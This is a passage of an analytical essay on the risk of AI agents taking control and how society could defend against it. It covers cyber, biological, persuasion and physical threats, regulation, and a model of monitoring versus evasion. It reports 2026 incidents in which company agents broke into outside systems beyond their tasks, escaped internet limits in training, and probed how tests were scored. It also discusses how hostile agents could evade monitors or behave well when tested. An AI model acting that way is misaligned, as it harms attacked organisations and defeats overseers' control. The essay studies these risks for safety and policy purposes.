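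Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That leaves him with alarming options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AI that people can't correct.

Trust seems a particularly serious problem. Suppose a friendly AI tells a government that a foreign data centre is running a hostile agent and asks for permission to disable it. A hostile AI might make the same request to get rid of a competitor. Officials who couldn't check the claim would have good reason to refuse both, especially if they had just discovered that another company's agents had been lying to them.

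Seth Herd makes a related argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He considers a future in which AI systems do what their owners want, but more and more groups own systems that can improve themselves. Herd thinks somebody vicious will eventually order an attack while better people are still hoping for peace. He expects the first groups with such AI to foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

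A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that "pivotal act" can mean either taking control of the world forever or stopping any other AI from taking control for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier. This distinction is also a good reply to Byrnes, since a friendly AI wouldn't need to defeat every possible attack if it could help governments keep large numbers of chips away from anyone planning one. But the governments would have to agree, and they would still need a way to check the AI's advice.

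Herd thinks defences like Buterin's would work against early AGI, but not for long against a superintelligence that could invent new strategies. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, he called them a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years, though he thought this stopgap might be crucial.

### What a head start is worth

The developers of the best AI could use such a period to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is likely to be one. As chips and training methods improve, the cost of any given ability falls. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. More and more people can therefore build AI that only the richest companies could build a few years earlier.

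But the same improvements let the richest companies build even better models. These companies will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, and will have some time before it spreads. They can use that time for defence, for example by having their models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The value of the head start depends heavily on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they have four months and fix half of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 94% by the end. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed only 34%.

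Pilz and colleagues list several things that could make a lead less useful:

- Some fields may strongly favour attack. A very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model had designed.
- An ability may have a ceiling, so that followers catch up once the leader can hardly improve. The leader could still run many more copies.
- Defenders may need legal permission, for example to let an AI act inside sensitive networks or to monitor private messages for signs of manipulation.
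- The most advanced models may be too hard to control for anyone to use them safely.

The last of these matters most here. Pilz and colleagues mostly analyse careless or malicious people using weaker models, and they assume that the leader can rely on its own models. If the leader's agents are hostile, the attackers have the head start. Defenders would then benefit from whatever lets others catch up quickly, which Pilz and colleagues mostly treat as a danger.

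### Hacking

The balance may also differ a lot between fields. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that a single AI system can favour attack in one use and defence in another. They think attack often has a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and cooperation than protecting everything. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it how large the advantage is in practice.

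AI has improved most visibly at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported at the end of 2025 that the models it tested completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human professional an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three out of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

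AISI warned that the simulated network was easier than many real ones, because it had no security staff trying to stop the intruder and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. So the result shows that an AI can carry out a long attack without help on a poorly defended network, but it is much weaker evidence of what an AI could do against a well-defended one.

In that test, people had told the AI to attack. A later test is more relevant to agents that act on their own. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports AISI's findings on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its anti-hacking filters switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these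 attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of the task.

The test was entirely simulated, and an agent may exceed its limits just to finish a task, without wanting lasting power. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can do something like this in the real world. Together, these results suggest that hacking by AI agents can be a danger even when no criminal is giving the instructions.

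Defenders have also benefited somewhat from the same models. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In September OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Both are attempts to use a head start as Pilz and colleagues describe.

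Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software's maintainers had so far fixed less than 1% of them. The programme had only just begun, and nobody could have fixed thousands of flaws in a few weeks. But the backlog does show that AI can now find flaws much faster than people can check the reports, write fixes that don't break something else, and persuade everyone to install them.

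If AI takes over most of that work too, the defenders could end up in the bottom left of the table, with about one flaw left. For now they are probably much further right. Large technology companies will improve fastest, and hospitals, schools and water companies will probably take years longer. An agent that wanted chaos could attack these slower organisations, but one that wanted to steal a rival's AI or take over its chips would have to get past some of the best defenders in the world.

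### Disease

Much of the evidence on biology is about whether AI helps amateurs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked on ordinary laboratory skills that would also be relevant to misuse. About half could use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

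Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), so the difference means very little. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

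The trial is good evidence that, in the summer of 2025, models that scored highly on biology exams didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Later models are considerably more capable, and one trial of this size can't rule out a substantial effect even for the older ones.

The trial was also about misuse by people. Unlike a beginner, a hostile agent may understand the science very well but be unable to do the physical work itself. If it had to rely on unskilled helpers, the trial suggests they would often fail. The trial provides little evidence about an agent that could deceive experienced scientists or control an automated laboratory.

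Even so, defence against disease looks harder than defence against hacking. Developers can send a software fix around the world in a day, but regulators first approved a fully tested Covid vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Some governments hope to cut this to 100 days. If cases double every week, ten cases become about 200,000 in that time. A vaccine alone would therefore come too late to prevent a disaster, although it could still save most people.

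Measures that work against any germ do not have this delay, which is why Buterin emphasises clean air. They also come closest to the full coverage that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin also imagines tiny filters inside people's noses and lungs, and a system that would automatically turn the discovery of a germ into instructions for adjusting the immune system. He acknowledges that these are science fiction. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps already exist, but most buildings don't have good ones.

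A pandemic would also hurt people without directly harming computers, which seems to give an agent a great advantage. But it would kill some of the people who keep the power on, so the agent would have to be able to do without them or be confident that enough of them would survive and keep working.

### Persuasion

An agent that can't do something itself might persuade a person to do it. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

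*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint also from AISI and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuasion, though giving to charity isn't really acting against one's own interests.

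In both studies the researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results are evidence of what people could do with it. An agent with its own goals could use the same skill. But the participants had agreed to take part, and nobody asked them to do anything dangerous. Getting someone to give a few pounds is weak evidence that an AI could get an engineer to disable a safety system.

An agent could ask many engineers for help, but any of them might report it. Suppose one engineer in a thousand would agree and one in ten would report the conversation. The agent would have about a 1% chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it. If nobody reported anything, it could keep asking until somebody agreed. Simple reporting rules may therefore protect an organisation better than training staff to resist every argument.

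Persuasive AI can also help defenders by talking people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment with more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But a hostile agent can use any claim that works, including false ones that an honest assistant can't use. The 2025 study suggests that this could be a real disadvantage for the assistant, though nobody has measured how large it would be when the two argue against each other.

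### Physical force

In a direct physical conflict, AI agents would start with a severe weakness, because they depend on industries that people run. The world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 800 workers in all occupations. Most are arms fixed to one spot. People still build power lines, repair cooling systems, drive most lorries and mine nearly all the metal. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

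An agent that defeated every army in 2026 would still need people to do this work. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, but people who are still essential can strike, sabotage equipment or work badly. A sudden, violent seizure of power would be much less attractive to the agent than one that left industry intact, and it might fail after appearing to succeed.

Robots and autonomous weapons could remove this weakness, and could also change which side benefits from larger forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship under missile attack. If the ship has one interceptor per missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, two out of ten missiles get through on average. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 20 get through. To reverse this, defenders would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way.

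Swarms of drones might be different, because defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely, and deal with several attackers in turn. Enough of them could more plausibly cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain, and that larger swarms will probably help attackers at first.

All of this assumes that attackers and defenders each control their own machines. If a hostile agent also controls the defenders' drones, it makes little difference whether the technology favours attack or defence. The same applies to automated power stations and factories. Human-run industry protects people only while they keep running it, and they have strong commercial reasons to automate it.

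## How well society can oversee AI developers and deployers

A company that hands its power stations or its software to AI agents keeps the savings, while everyone shares the risk that the agents are hostile. People outside the company therefore need to be able to see what it is training and deploying, judge how dangerous that is, and force the company to change or stop in time.

Each ability is of little use without the others. A health inspector with the power to close any restaurant can't protect diners if nobody lets her into the kitchen, if she can't recognise spoiled meat, or if she visits only once every ten years.

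The scientific difficulty in overseeing AI is mostly in judging the models. An agent that understands its situation can behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested, so overseers with full access to a model could still misjudge it. Compelling a company to comply is mostly a matter of law and politics, and how long overseers have to act depends on the speed of takeoff.

Overseers need the same abilities for deployers, the firms and public bodies that use agents. Deployers far outnumber developers, and most know less about the model than the company that trained it. Most of the new rules concern developers, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

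### Internal deployment

Thousands of outsiders start trying out a new model within hours of its release. If a company keeps a model for its own use, outsiders may not know it exists, and the company may run it with fewer safeguards than a public product would have.

Oversight is hardest when a company uses such a model for AI research. The agents help to train the next model, so hostile goals could carry over to it. The work also gives the company a lead over its competitors, so it has a strong reason to continue and to keep the details secret. METR has studied Anthropic, but the public can't see much of the evidence behind that study. The faster the agents work, the more the company has to rely on other AI systems to check the results.

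Rules that take effect when a model goes on sale don't cover the period when the company uses it internally. Suppose a company uses each model internally for six months before releasing it, and its models improve by 30 points a year on the Epoch index. Regulators who examine only released models will always see models about 15 points behind those doing the company's research, a gap equal to a year of progress at the average pace since 2024.

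### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests or internal research. Who noticed these break-ins, and how quickly, is the best evidence so far of how well people can see what AI companies are doing.

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

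OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. It emailed the Australian agency that runs the website on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They took the website offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

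The Australian government did not detect the intrusion on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the breach might have stayed undiscovered if the company hadn't emailed about it. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, but that it should have told those affected much sooner.

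Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. If OpenAI had had to report the breach within three days of recording it, Australia would have known after 57 days instead of 83. But most of the delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that part, companies would have to watch their agents much more closely while the agents are working.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records, with help from its own AI models. Using AI is probably the only practical way to review so much material. But if the reviewing models were hostile too, they could leave out the worst cases, much as Kokotajlo feared that misaligned AIs would leave gaps in the defences they built.

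Hugging Face noticed the attack against it before OpenAI did. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 agents took part, so even a large and conspicuous operation went on for days without the agents' developer stopping it.

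At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests that went back to April. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a later disclosure that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief second-hand report, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May.

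None of these incidents seems to have been an attempt to take over anything. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The agent in Australia was trying to answer a question about public spending. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about what a world-state maximiser would do, but they do test how well overseers could catch one. They probably make oversight look more effective than it would be against an agent planning a takeover, which would have more reason to cover its tracks.

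### What the law can do

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, monitor their models after release, report serious incidents and have outside experts test the models. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these duties. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it.

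The Commission still struggles to find out what companies and their AI agents are doing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists in November that companies had reported incidents but that she lacked the full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, a problem that reporting duties alone can't fix. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has also begun assessing how far companies have automated AI research.

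It is unclear whether the law covers internal deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, regulators could act against an internal agent only after it had escaped, which would be too late if the agent could take lasting control.

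A broader reading may be possible, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. December is more than four months after the Hugging Face attack, and on the trend METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete nearly doubles in that time. Even if the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, its developer could still use it for research in California.

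California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, since they may be the only people who can warn the public about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

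Developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the state might never have heard about a breach like the Australian one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in sales. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report.

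The federal government has mostly tried to limit what states can do. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died there. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

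Congress may become more active in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and promised to investigate AI companies, though they think states may still move faster. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he objects to a proposal to stop states from making such rules for three years, because three years "is a lifetime in AI".

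### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with four layers of checks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure they don't hack anything.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
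- An outside auditor checks both.
- Independent members of the company's board read the audits and make managers fix any problems.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it deals with the period before release more directly than the EU's law. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies would also choose and pay their own auditors, who might worry about losing the work if they were too critical.

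On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, and that Clayton said on *My View with Lara Trump* that companies are responsible if their products hack websites. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation that will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The public could learn a lot about past incidents from it,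 but an investigation of this kind is too slow to catch an agent in the act.

### Whether companies stop themselves

For now, the people most able to stop a dangerous agent work for the company that built it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its security tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

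On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

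These decisions show that a leading company can stop, even while racing competitors and at considerable cost. They also show the limits of leaving oversight to the company alone. Each pause followed an incident, the company decided how much to pause and when to resume, and outsiders had little way to check. The September escape came only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself prevent internal use, although OpenAI's pause on tool use covered some of it.

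Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But companies in a close race won't have such a lead, and that is when they are most likely to skimp on safety. A law that applied to all of them would remove much of this problem.

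### A race between monitoring and misbehaviour

As AI does more of the work of building and checking new AI, oversight depends on whether systems that help people see what is happening outpace systems that make it harder. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this competition in 2026. It divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same kind.

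Its central estimates start with the misbehaviour that companies already observe, in roughly 2.5% of tasks. If monitoring catches half of the misbehaviour, the true share is 5%. The other main assumptions are:

- About 6% of cooperative work accidentally leads to uncooperative work in the next generation. EleutherAI calls this leakage.
- Apart from leakage, the two pools are equally good at reproducing themselves.
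- Developers halve the frequency of a known problem in about four months, while the total amount of AI work doubles every five.
- A unit of uncooperative work produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative work produces monitoring.

Let q be the uncooperative share, and let O be the share of uncooperative work that developers catch and fix. Once AI does nearly all the work, the share of new work that would be uncooperative without any correction is

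G = 0.062 + 0.938 × q,

because it comes from the whole uncooperative pool and 6.2% of the cooperative one. Developers then catch a share O of it. EleutherAI assumes that they discard 70% of what they catch and turn the rest into cooperative work, so the uncooperative share of what remains is

(1 − O) × G / (1 − 0.7 × O × G).

O starts at about 28% and falls as the uncooperative pool grows, because a larger pool produces more evasion. When q reaches 25%, O is about 19% and G is about 0.30. The formula then gives 25% again, so the share stops growing. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it says the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. The 25% is a share of the work, not the chance of a takeover.

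The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems six times as fast | Just under 10% |
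| Developers fix known problems extremely fast | About 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

In this model, slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to uncooperative work taking over completely. Fixing problems faster stops helping after a point because developers can only fix the problems they have seen.

Warning signs help, but they can't show that things are going well. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended below the 10% line. When AI work caught up with human work, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's in some runs, and 60% of those ended well, compared with 29% of the rest. But every run that ended well looked almost the same as one that ended badly. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and records of their work, so that people can later apply better tests and find out how much the original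 ones missed.

EleutherAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. The model assumes that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself. This isn't true yet, so the result could be far too pessimistic. The model also keeps leakage constant, although more ambitious tasks may make misbehaviour more common. It assumes that governments and companies never respond to what they see, and that uncooperative AI only hides and never fights back. Several estimates have little evidence behind them. For example, EleutherAI says it has no strong reason to think evasion has an advantage of 2 rather than 10.

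The central estimates also don't suit world-state maximisers, which would be uncooperative whenever that served their goals. EleutherAI's version of AI 2027 fits them better, with leakage at 90% once the hostile Agent-4 appears. Developers would then have to become about 30 times as effective at both monitoring and fixing to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. Three times as much monitoring seems feasible, but a thirtyfold improvement in both would probably require a drastic slowdown.

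### Whether good oversight would be enough

People can sometimes keep control of AI agents without good oversight. In 2026 they were slow to see what agents were doing and slower to respond, but they kept control because the agents weren't trying to take it and probably couldn't have. Oversight becomes necessary if hostile agents get so far ahead that no likely defence would stop them from taking control. People then have to prevent such an attempt from being made, and oversight is the only available way to do that reliably.

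The best argument that very good oversight could be nearly sufficient is that it works before an attempt begins. If nobody deploys a dangerous agent, there are no attempts, so it doesn't matter how likely each would have been to succeed. A company that can't deploy a model without good evidence of its safety also has a strong commercial reason to pay for research that would produce that evidence.

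Oversight can help even when it can't keep every dangerous agent out. If regulators limit how much the leading company uses AI to speed up its research, they narrow the capability gap, because a four-month lead means a smaller difference in capability when progress is slower.

Slower progress also gives defenders more time. Even if they fix only 10% of the remaining flaws in their software each month, they will have fixed 72% after a year. But they will use the time well only if someone makes slow organisations install the fixes. Australia's health agency, for example, took five days to confirm and close a single flaw after OpenAI told it where to look.

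The argument that oversight is sufficient assumes that overseers can tell which agents are dangerous. Nobody can yet do this reliably for an agent that knows when it is being tested. Regulators could forbid companies to deploy any model they can't show to be safe, but this would be very expensive if most of the forbidden models were harmless. Good oversight therefore depends partly on scientific progress, which no law can guarantee.

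Oversight also has to cover everyone who could build such an agent. If regulators control nine developers perfectly and miss a tenth, safety still depends on people's defences and on how far ahead the tenth developer is. Open models make full coverage harder because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Regulators would then have to watch the people who run the models, or the chips they run on. Large chips are easier to track than files, but people get around the controls. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that a Singapore data centre company helped to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China, and a push in Congress for stricter controls.

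An overseer strong enough to close these gaps could be dangerous. As EleutherAI points out, a regulator able to halt all AI development would have a huge amount of power. A government could abuse that power, and a hostile agent could gain a great deal by deceiving or corrupting one central body. Publishing measurements of how AI systems behave would spread some of that power, since journalists, investors and other governments could act on the measurements.

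### Rival states and the threat of sabotage

No regulator can compel a company in a rival country to comply. Governments could agree to pause AI development together, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary agreement would hold. Armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause. Without a way to check, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

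A race also changes how much risk leaders will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that leaders who were afraid of falling behind might accept a chance of more than 10% of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. Overseers could therefore judge the danger correctly and still let the project go ahead.

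They propose deterrence instead. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so those rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to attempt such a project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and argue that the leading powers are already in this position.

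A state could sabotage a rival's AI project quietly at first, using spies to find out what the rival was building and then insiders or hackers to spoil its training runs. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues think such projects would be very hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

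They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable without work. States would need to make clear in advance how they would respond, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. States could build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. To help avoid attacking ordinary commercial services by mistake, they could also let each other inspect data centres, perhaps with AI inspectors that reported only whether a project followed the rules.

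The sabotage proposal addresses the main weakness of national regulation by giving states a way to compel each other. It could also slow the leader and so narrow the capability gap. But the saboteurs would still have to see AI research inside a foreign company and judge when it had become dangerous, which regulators struggle to do at home. Spies may do better than regulators because they don't have to wait for permission, but in a fast takeoff they might have only weeks.

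Deterrence could also go badly wrong. In the bargaining model of war, a state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to attack now, and this proposal relies on that same fear to keep the peace. States would probably use their own best AI agents for the sabotage, which would give those agents practice at breaking into the world's most important computers. Bombing a data centre would achieve little if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere.

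The threat of sabotage also works best against a state that is openly trying to dominate the others. A company whose agents are secretly hostile may look like any other successful business, even to its own government. Gradual displacement would be even less likely to provoke sabotage, because every state would be handing work to the same kinds of useful agents and would see no reason to attack the others for it.
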